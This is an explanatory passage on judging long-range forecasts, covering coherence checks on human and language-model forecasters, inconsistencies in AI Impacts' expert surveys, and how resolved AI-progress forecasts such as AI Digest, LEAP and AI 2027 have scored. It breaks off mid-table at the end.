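The expression in brackets is the chance of getting through one period without the event. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%. Tetlock and colleagues describe two mistaken shortcuts. Adding the yearly risks gives 100%, which would make war certain, and averaging them gives 1%, the same as the risk for a single year.

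The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war over 50 and 100 years have not resolved, but we can already compare them with the formula. The table shows what each group's average ten-year forecast implies for the longer horizons if the risk is constant.

| Horizon | Specialists' average | Implied by their 10-year figure | Generalists' average | Implied by their 10-year figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
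| 25 years | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 years | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
| 100 years | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The nuclear specialists' averages imply a nearly constant risk of about 0.5% a year, while the generalists' imply 1.4% a year in the first decade and less than 0.5% a year after that. Perhaps the generalists thought the years to 2007 would be unusually dangerous. They may also have anchored on their number for the first decade and raised it too little for the longer periods.

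A more innocent explanation is that the generalists disagreed with one another. Suppose half of a group gives nuclear war a 1% chance per decade and the other half gives it 25%. Their average for one decade is 13%. If they all apply the formula perfectly, their average for a century is 52%, well short of the 75% that the formula gives when applied to the 13% average. One person who thinks the two rates equally likely should also say 52%. So a forecast below the formula's figure is not necessarily a mistake. The only strict rule is that the probability of an event can't fall as the period gets longer, and Tetlock had reminded the forecasters of this in the instructions.

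Forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders rose by an average of four percentage points between the 5-year and 10-year horizons and by another eight between 10 and 25 years, so the forecasters did allow for time. Tetlock's team then used each five-year forecast to calculate what the later ones should have been, both with the formula and by simple addition. If someone gave probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80% for the three horizons, the formula implies 36% and 67% for the later two, an average gap of 13.5 points from the actual forecasts. Addition implies 40% and 100%, an average gap of 15 points. Across all the forecasts, the average gap was 8 points for the formula and 10 for addition. When people had given a five-year probability of 10% or more, their later forecasts were mostly lower than the formula's.

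These gaps are hard to interpret because the answer scale had ten-point steps, which turned many small probabilities into zeros. Someone who believed that a country had a 4% chance of changing in any five-year period would correctly have entered 0%, 10% and 20%. But the formula turns a five-year forecast of 0% into 0% for every later horizon, so this person would show a gap of 15 points, almost twice the average, even though their beliefs were coherent.

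Tetlock's team took the nuclear forecasts as a sign that coherence goes with accuracy, because the specialists were more accurate than the generalists and their forecasts of 10% or more were also the closest to the formula. However, when the team analysed all the gaps on both subjects, expertise made no significant difference (p = 0.31). The team also considered whether the formula might be wrong because the risk of border changes can speed up or slow down, but did not think this applied to 1997 to 2022. Yet 10% of the borders changed within five years, which by the formula would have meant 19% within ten years and 41% within 25. The actual figures were 13% and 23%. Wide differences in risk between borders would also produce this pattern, for the same reason as in the group that disagreed about nuclear war. Under either explanation, border forecasters who raised their probabilities less than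 the formula required were often closer to what happened.

A direct test would leave out the forecasts that start at zero, calculate a coherence score and an accuracy score for each of the 47 forecasters, and correlate the two scores. Comparing specialists with generalists is a poor substitute, because the two groups differ in many ways besides coherence.

### Checks on language models

Language models are easier to study this way, because researchers can ask them thousands of linked questions without one answer influencing the next. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 like this. The model gave different probabilities for the same event when the question was reworded, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite did not add up to 100%. Some of its forecasts went both up and down over time when logically they could move in only one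 direction. Among the systems in the study that already outperform people, the more consistent ones did not necessarily do better on the usual measures of performance.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked whether consistency predicts accuracy in forecasting. The table shows four of the ten checks they used.

| Check | Rule | Example of a failure |
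|---|---|---|
| Negation | An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 50% that a bill passes, 70% that it does not |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then B is at least as likely as A | 5% for extinction, 3% for a population fall of at least half |
| Conditional | Chance of A × chance of B if A happens = chance of both | 50% for A, 40% for B if A happens, 35% for both |
| Expected evidence | The chance of A is the average of its chances with and without B, weighted by the chance of B | 50% for B; 30% for A with B and 10% without; 35% for A overall |

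To compare failures of different kinds, they measured how much money a trader could make from each. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell him two tickets at 60 cents, each of which pays a dollar if its party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most a dollar. Paleka and colleagues used a more elaborate kind of market, in which the guaranteed profit from a failed negation check is

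Profit = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

where a is the probability of the event and b the probability of its opposite. It is zero when a and b add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of 0.01, which the researchers chose as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points away from a total of 100%, but give a profit of 0.06. The measure is therefore stricter about probabilities near 0 or 1, which suits questions about tail risks.

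The researchers tested eight language models from 2024, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to OpenAI's o1-preview. The questions came from forecasting sites and news articles, and all had resolved by late August 2024. The models' average consistency correlated strongly with their Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 on some checks, including those on conditional probabilities, but weak on others.

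Some checks are easier to pass without thinking. A model that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten, including negation, but fails the conditional check, which would require it to answer 25% for both events happening. This may be one reason why conditional questions were more informative. The models also differed widely in ability, and a general improvement in reasoning would make a model both more consistent and more accurate. A correlation of 0.9 across such a range is therefore weak evidence that the more consistent of two experienced experts is also the more accurate.

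Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a model more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asked the model a set of related questions and adjusted the answers until a trader could no longer profit from them. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks the program had used, but they did no better on other checks and were no more accurate. Consistency seems to have been a by-product of good forecasting in these models, and it stopped being a useful sign of it once someone aimed for consistency directly. A tournament that paid people for coherent answers might produce the same result, since entrants could easily remove the contradictions from a set of guesses with a spreadsheet.

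All these questions resolved within months. The researchers have also published 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve by 2028, which will show whether the correlation holds over a few years, but not whether it holds over 25 years.

### Two dates for the same machines

The best-known forecasts of AI progress fail a consistency check by half a century. Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences, using nearly the same questions each time (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). Some respondents are asked when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others are asked when every occupation will be fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the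 date for tasks.

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest edition of the survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task by 2042 but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. The next table adds the earlier editions. The occupation dates for the 2022 and 2023 editions are from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

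| Asked in | Respondents | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation | Wait for occupations divided by wait for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | not comparable | |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 3.8 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 4.1 |

(For 2016, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median answer of 100 years for occupations, but the other dates in the table come from a more complicated way of combining people's answers.)

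In each of the last three editions, people expected to wait about four times as long for the occupations as for the tasks. The gap between the two dates has shrunk from 105 years to 56, but this is weak evidence of progress towards coherence because the ratio has hardly changed.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* makes clear that different people answered the two questions, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. But with hundreds of researchers in each group, a difference this large is unlikely to come from who got which question, and must come mostly from the questions themselves. "Every occupation" may bring to mind surgeons and judges, along with licences, customers and trade unions, while "every task" may suggest a list of technical problems. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, but thinks that differences in definition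 and wording explain part of it.

The gap puts a lower limit on the error. A coherent group would put the date for occupations no later than the date for tasks. The published dates are 56 years apart in the wrong order, so at least one of them is 28 years or more from where a coherent group would have put it. News reports usually give only the earlier date. AI Impacts acknowledged in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that its own headline date "biasedly" left out the question about occupations.

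The surveys also vary the form of the question. Some respondents name the year by which they think an event has a 50% chance of happening, while others give the probability that it will happen within a fixed number of years. Both forms describe the same belief, so someone who names a year 20 years away for machines doing every task should also give a 50% chance of it happening within 20 years. In practice, people who give probabilities tend to imply later dates than people who name years. A reader comparing two surveys therefore needs to know which form each used before concluding that opinion has changed.

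In the same surveys, answers about extinction depend less on wording. In 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. When another version asked about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control AI systems, the median was 10%, although this is only one of the ways AI could cause it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by pointing out that four questions of this kind received similar answers, with a median of 5% on all but one.

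The average answers support that defence. In 2023 they were 16.2% for the general question and 19.4% for the one about control, a much smaller difference than the doubling of the median. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. In the latest edition, the average was 18.3% for the general question and 18.2% for all three versions together. The median for the general question was 10%, and 51% of researchers across the three versions gave at least 10%, so a slightly different sample might have produced a much lower median.

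The latest figures have other weaknesses that a consistency check would not reveal. Only 10% of the invited researchers responded. AI Impacts also thinks its survey underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences it samples from.

### Revisions that nobody should see coming

A coherent forecaster's estimate of a probability today equals the average of the estimates they expect to give later, so they can't expect to revise it in a particular direction. This rule limited how far participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk could expect their estimates to move, and it also applies to revisions over many years.

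Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this rule into a test. They measure movement by adding up the squared changes in the probability. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Suppose an analyst gives a country a 20% chance of testing a nuclear weapon by 2040. Inspectors will visit next year, and she thinks they have a 25% chance of finding a secret plant. If they find one, she would raise her forecast to 50%. Otherwise she would lower it to 10%.

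| What the inspectors find | Chance | New probability | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secret plant | 25% | 50% | 0.09 | −0.09 |
| Nothing | 75% | 10% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Average | | 20% | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The two numbers differ in each row, and finding a plant would leave her less certain than before, but only the averages have to match. They do here because her average new probability is still 20%. If she planned to move to 70% after finding a plant, that average would be 25%, and she should raise her forecast today.

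The test needs no outcomes, so researchers can apply it to forecasts about 2100. If people's movement is larger on average than their fall in uncertainty, they are overreacting to news. For example, an analyst who goes from 20% to 50% and back twice has a total movement of 0.36 but ends as uncertain as she began. If movement is smaller on average, people are reacting too little. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. Most yearly news about a distant event is weak evidence, so long-range forecasters may well overreact to it.

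This test needs many cases because it relies on averages. In the inspection example, the difference between movement and the fall in uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.10. A researcher would need about 170 independent forecasts of this kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an average excess of 0.02.

A single series of revisions can't show that a forecaster is inconsistent, even if every revision goes the same way. Someone who gives nuclear war a 10% chance in the next ten years should lower the figure slightly after each quiet year, to about 9%, then 8%. If she is right about the risk, there is a 90% chance that she will make ten downward revisions in a row. Her movement will then be tiny compared with her fall in uncertainty, and she will seem to have hardly reacted to anything. In the other 10% of cases, war breaks out and her probability jumps to 100%, which accounts for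 nearly all of the expected movement.

AI Impacts' forecast date for machines doing every task moved earlier three times, from 2061 to 2059, 2047 and 2042. These revisions are weak evidence that researchers keep underestimating AI and that the next date should be earlier still. If each revision was equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. The first change was only two years, between two different samples. The other two followed the same event, the sudden success of language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

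A median date also behaves differently from a probability. If the risk of an event is constant, the median stays the same number of years away, so the date moves one year later for every year without the event. The 2016 researchers put the median 45 years ahead. A group that assumed constant risk and received no news would have given a median of 2069 in 2024. The actual answer was 27 years earlier, so the researchers changed their minds by more than the difference between the two surveys' dates. The revision is therefore more surprising, but a rational forecaster can also make a large revision after unexpected news.

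The Metaculus forecasts show that one run of revisions reveals little about the next. Between early 2022 and spring 2023, the community's date for the first general AI system moved from around mid-century to the early 2030s. Someone extending that trend would have expected still earlier dates, but the date levelled off. In 2025, three of the *AI 2027* authors moved their own dates later. The Metaculus date is also flawed evidence about any person's reasoning, because the crowd changes. New members with earlier dates can shift the median even if nobody revises a forecast.

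A better test would follow the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of AI scientists, economists, skilled forecasters and others whom the institute surveys every month. In a wave in April and May 2026, the institute asked them again about their AI timelines. If it asks each person in every wave for the probability of the same events by the same fixed dates, it can calculate how far each person's forecasts moved and how much their uncertainty fell. It would still need questions on many unrelated subjects, because one breakthrough in AI would move all the AI forecasts together.

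### Coherent forecasters who disagree

Inconsistent forecasts can't all be right, but consistent ones may all be wrong. Someone who treats every event as an independent coin flip, and calculates all the combinations correctly, would pass all ten of Paleka and colleagues' checks with a Brier score of 0.25. One forecaster might put the risk of extinction at 1% a year and another at 0.001%. By the cumulative-risk formula, they should put the risk over the next century at 63.4% and 0.1% respectively. If both do, their forecasts are equally coherent, and consistency checks can't show which is more accurate.

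Forecasts can also seem contradictory until someone reads the questions closely. The Metaculus community once gave extinction by 2100 a 0.5% chance, while a series of related questions implied a 3.5% chance that the population would fall by at least 95%. These forecasts are compatible if about one in seven such collapses would kill everyone, though one critic treated such numbers as conflicting. The check was still useful because it exposed a belief about how likely the last few hundred million people would be to survive, which forecasters can now debate.

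Grant-makers can use these checks to find forecasts that depend on how the question was asked. A funder who had planned around 2042 would learn from the occupations question that the same research community could as easily have given 2098. To judge which date to trust more, the funder needs resolved forecasts from the same surveys.

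## How expert forecasts of AI progress have scored so far

Some forecasts of AI progress have resolved, but few come from the surveys that supply the best-known dates. The oldest are predictions that human-level AI would arrive by dates that have now passed. Most of the others are about narrower targets, such as the best score on a test by the end of a given year.

### Predictions since 1950

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range and the year with a 50% chance if someone gave probabilities.

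Armstrong and Sotala found that predicted dates for the arrival of AI were often fifty years apart. A common prediction was 16 to 25 years from the time of writing, made by 34% of experts and 39% of non-experts. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their time horizons were much like those of the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than other people at predicting when AI would arrive. They also rejected the theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

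*Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) reported that Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts apparently rested on a misread spreadsheet, and they agreed. The column they used recorded how people had reached their dates, not whether they were experts. An expert who gave a calculation therefore counted as a non-expert. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's field.

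| Forecasters | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

Researchers on general AI do seem to expect it sooner than other groups, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". This may be because they know more, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected general AI soon.

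Even with correct labels, the original comparison would have been inconclusive. With 62 predictions in one group and 33 in the other, the 95% interval for the difference between 34% and 39% runs from 26 points fewer among experts to 15 points more. More importantly, the review could not measure accuracy, because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012. Every prediction that had come due was wrong, and those with later dates, such as a 1970 prediction that human-level AI was fifty years away, could not yet be judged.

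Repeatedly predicting that AI is about 20 years away is also weaker evidence of poor judgment than it seems. If three people, writing in 1950, 1970 and 1990, had each correctly given AI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance of no AI by 2010.

People who publish dates may also be unusually optimistic. The database appears to count a 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie as one prediction, although it covered many more people than made the well-known individual predictions of the time. Most of the computer scientists surveyed did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

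### Scoring a date before the event

Suppose one person gave human-level AI a 30% chance by a date that has now passed, and another gave it 5%. If it did not arrive, their log scores are

ln(0.70) = −0.36 and ln(0.95) = −0.05

The second person, who gave a 95% chance that AI would not arrive, has a better score than the first, who gave 70%. But the evidence favours the second person by only 1.36 to 1 (0.95 ÷ 0.70). If AI had arrived, the evidence would have favoured the first person by 6 to 1 (0.30 ÷ 0.05).

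Waiting longer adds evidence slowly. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of arriving in each year and another gives it 1%.

| Years without AI | Odds in favour of the 1% forecaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 10 | 2.6 to 1 |
| 20 | 6.7 to 1 |
| 32 | 21 to 1 |

If AI arrived in the first year, the evidence would favour a forecaster who gave that a 10% chance over one who gave it 1%, by 10 to 1. The evidence could therefore quickly favour people who expect AI soon, but it would take decades to favour those who expect it late as strongly.

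To score a forecast early, an evaluator needs the probability it gave that the event would happen by a date that has since passed. If a forecaster gives only a median date of 2045, an evaluator can't score the forecast in 2030, because that median is compatible with very different probabilities of the event happening by 2030. Surveys should therefore ask for probabilities by several fixed dates as well as a median.

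### Milestones and the first benchmark contest

AI Impacts also surveys researchers about milestones short of general AI. In the 2016 survey, the median forecasts included 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing a high-school essay, 2027 for driving a truck and 2049 for writing a bestselling book. Language models could write respectable school essays by about 2023.

A median date leaves a 50% chance that the event comes sooner, so one early arrival doesn't show that a forecast was wrong. To judge the whole set fairly, a researcher would add up the probabilities that respondents gave to each milestone being reached by, say, 2026, and compare the total with the number reached by then. If 32 milestones had an average probability of 40%, about 13 should have been reached. Looking only at the milestones already reached would make the respondents seem too cautious, because those that arrive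 earlier than forecast are counted before those that arrive late. Someone would also have to judge whether some milestones had been reached, such as a machine writing essays that deserve high grades.

Forecasts of benchmark results take less judgment to score, because benchmarks are standard tests with numerical scores. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest in which forecasters predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the best system then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022, but the best system scored 50%, far outside the range they considered 90% likely. They had not expected such a score until 2025. On MMLU's exam questions, they expected 57% and the best system scored 68%. Progress was slower than they expected on a third benchmark, which tests whether image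 classifiers can resist deliberate tampering.

The forecasters' error on MATH was large, but smaller than the error from assuming no change. The benchmark was only months old, so they had no long trend to extrapolate.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast that year's AI progress, and 421 took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the results. About three-quarters of the participants had some experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Participants expected much faster progress than most researchers did. Half of them expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

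The table compares their median forecasts with a "no change" rule. The starting scores include results from o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of the median | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 points | 9.2 points |
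| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 points | 47 points |
| OSWorld (ordinary computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 points | 48.1 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 points | 16.7 points |

The median forecast beat "no change" on all five, though only narrowly on SWE-bench. Some of its accuracy was luck, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled on FrontierMath. The median there was about 30% below the outcome among people who answered before o3's release and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

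The measurements also changed during the year. OSWorld's makers altered most of its tasks in July, and the final RE-Bench score covered only five of the seven original problems. On SWE-bench, faulty questions may explain part of the forecast error. Epoch AI doubted this, but OpenAI audited 138 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. These make up about 16% of the benchmark.

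Forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse. The participants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. About 0.6% did, and a forecast of no change would have been more accurate.

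Three resolved questions were about OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median participant gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise by a level, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is (0.16 + 0.12 + 0.49) ÷ 3 = 0.26, slightly worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. Three related decisions by one company are far too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill.

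Some participants also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. These ranges contained it between 70% and 87% of the time on the benchmarks, but only 58% of the time on revenue. The average across all seven questions was 77%, close to 80%. But the 906 ranges were for only seven outcomes, so one different outcome could have changed the average considerably.

### A panel that forecasts every month

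The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The panel has 339 experts, alongside superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Differences between experts account for about half the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounts for the rest. Most of the panel's questions are still open, but the table shows three with early evidence.

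| Question | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score in 2026 on hard programming problems (LiveCodeBench Pro) | 14% | not given | 33% |
| Longest tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Year when AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 | roughly level in July 2026 |

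The first forecast was too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The median expert had not expected that score until the end of 2030.

However, the result was less surprising than it looks because, as a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. Earlier models had solved only one each, though together they had solved three different problems. A model that could solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. The question was also about the best score by any model, so each new model is another chance for a lucky result. Someone who judged the models' ability correctly could still have forecast too low a maximum.

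The second question uses a measure from METR, which times how long skilled people take to do software tasks and then gives the tasks to AI systems. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks that any system completed 80% of the time took people about 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. That was already above the public's median forecast of 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that more than seven months of the year remained, so the experts' median of 3.4 hours would probably be too low as well.

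On the third question, the superforecasters expected AI to overtake them sooner than the experts did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) adds that many of the superforecasters did not think being overtaken would show that AI had better judgement. They expected AI to benefit from questions about weather, sport and finance, and from having many systems enter the competition.

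Later results from other contests suggest the progress was real. In September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The p-value of 0.935 implies a 95% interval of roughly six points either side of zero, so either team could still be somewhat better. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, the forecaster de Neufville (2026) reversed his view from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people.

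### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made the opposite error by predicting faster progress than occurred. Its authors graded its first year in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each quantitative prediction, they compared the actual pace of change with the scenario's. A pace of 1 means that progress matched the scenario, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. They estimated the overall pace at about 0.65.

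| Prediction | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the authors combined the 15 predictions. Seven concerned computing power, which grew mostly as expected. The mean pace across all 15 is 0.75 and the median is 0.84. The authors averaged by category instead, because they considered computing power less informative than what AI could do. They chose this method after the outcomes were known, but it lowered their grade, so self-interest probably doesn't explain the choice.

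Progress on METR's measure was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the authors' model, but 0.66 times as fast as in their published curve, which contained an error. Their estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research also scored badly. In a reply on the site Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that this was mostly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the start of the scenario.

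*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) graded the scenario again in August 2026 and put the pace of progress at 0.7 to 0.9 times the scenario's. This is not clear evidence that progress was catching up with the scenario, because the update dropped the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the bad miss on SWE-bench. It rated the prediction about public concern over AI as the scenario's largest error. It also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted for mid-2026.

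A pace below 1 also does not mean that the authors' real forecasts were too fast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the authors, says they gave up some plausibility for detail and that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication, all three authors whose medians were given earlier expected the most powerful AI to arrive later than it does in the scenario. The grades therefore test the story more directly than the authors' beliefs. Scoring their beliefs would require probabilities, which most of the predictions lacked.

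Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast for the years to 2026 predicted some events too late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* notes that he expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI victories at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both came in late 2022. Some other people's forecasts for 2025 were much too fast. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human, and a forecast that gave a 60% chance of an OpenAI model solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. The reviewer judged that neither happened.

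Annual predictions also have a mixed record. The State of AI Report, a yearly review, graded 69 of its own forecasts from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. This success rate is weak evidence of skill because the forecasts had no probabilities attached and there is no baseline to compare them with.

### Whether anyone beat the trend

The participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat a rule that extended current trends. None of the newer exercises published a score for such a rule, so there is still no good evidence that expert panels forecast AI better than simple trend extrapolation. In some cases the panels might have done better by extrapolating. Epoch AI thinks that forecasters underestimated Cybench results partly because many did not extrapolate the existing trend. A forecaster who tripled the companies' actual revenue of $6.4 billion at the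 end of 2024 would have predicted $19.2 billion, which is still much too low but closer than the median forecast of $16 billion.

LEAP's question about task length shows how much the choice of trend matters. METR's measurements from 2019 to 2025 implied a doubling about every seven months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% measure was doubling every 4.2 months. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, the two rates give

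7 months: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026

4.2 months: 6.0 hours by the end of 2026

The median expert's forecast of 3.4 hours matches the slower trend exactly. If the outcome is five hours, the experts will have tied with the slower trend and lost to the faster one. Survey organizers could avoid this ambiguity by publishing a trend forecast, with the years of data it uses, before anyone answers. That forecast would also need a probability range, because the experts give ranges and a single line would be at a disadvantage.

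### One pace behind many questions

The answers to most AI forecasting questions depend on the overall pace of progress. If companies find a better way to train models, scores rise in mathematics, programming and hacking at about the same time.

Suppose that each year is equally likely to be fast or slow for AI. In a fast year, 70% of benchmark targets are met, and in a slow year, 30% are. An optimist always gives every target a 70% chance, and a pessimist always says 30%. Neither can tell which kind of year is coming. Now suppose the year is fast and 21 of 30 targets are met.

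| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Odds from multiplying the probabilities as if the questions were independent | 26,000 to 1 in favour | |

The odds greatly overstate the evidence of skill, because the optimist has been right about only one thing, whether progress that year would be fast or slow. A coin-tosser would have had an even chance of getting that right, so the result favours someone who can always foresee the pace over a coin-tosser by just 2 to 1. To reach 20 to 1, the optimist would have to be right five years in a row and be willing to forecast slow years.

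Real AI questions are less correlated than this, but even a weak correlation reduces the effective sample size. The Metaculus forecasts that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 are among the longest records in the field. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reports that 69 of their 111 questions had resolved by June 2023. If every pair of those 69 questions had a correlation of 0.1, their effective sample size would be about nine.

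Different studies also share outcomes. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both used MATH and MMLU, and forecasters in both were surprised by the success of large language models, so these are closer to one failure than two. Similarly, the AI Digest participants and *AI 2027* both overestimated SWE-bench scores in 2025, and faulty benchmark questions could have lowered the actual scores for both.

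One remedy is to separate errors about the general pace of progress from errors specific to each benchmark. On the four AI Digest benchmarks scored in percentages, the outcomes differed from the median forecast by +20, +12.6, +0.7 and −7.1 points. The average difference is +6.6 points, with a standard error of 6.0, so the participants' general underestimate could easily be chance. Subtracting the average leaves the specific errors, such as expecting too little progress on hacking compared with software repairs. A forecaster who repeatedly got those comparisons right would show knowledge of AI that did not depend on guessing the general pace, but four benchmarks are too few to demonstrate this.

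Testing whether forecasters know the pace of AI progress takes many years, preferably including some in which progress slows. LEAP could eventually provide such a test if it keeps asking the same people. Scoring the panel's forecasts of hiring, company values and data centres separately would help, because these depend on more than the models' abilities.

### From benchmarks to dates and dangers

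In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than the others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their average scores were −0.01 and 0.06 (p = 0.39), while individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. According to Epoch AI, Lifland and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, disagree about when general AI will come largely because they disagree about what benchmark scores mean. Scoring their benchmark forecasts would therefore not settle who is right about the timing.

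Ajeya Cotra's record shows that someone can forecast benchmarks well and still be wrong about when advanced AI will arrive. She came third in the AI Digest survey. An earlier model of hers predicted the arrival date by estimating how much computing power advanced AI would need, and an error in one input was enough to make that date wrong. According to a retrospective quoted by a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong, she was nearly right about spending and the price of computing. But she expected the efficiency of AI algorithms to improve by 30% a year, and the retrospective put the actual rate at 200%. Over five years, efficiency would grow 3.7-fold at the first rate and 243-fold at the second.

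Newer forecasting models also depend on an input that is hard to measure. The August update of *AI 2027*, for example, estimates how many times faster AI makes programmers at the leading companies. In Kokotajlo's simple version, the speed-up minus one doubles every five months until programmers are 20 times faster, at which point AI could replace them.

| Speed-up today | Basis | Months until 20 times faster |
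|---|---|---|
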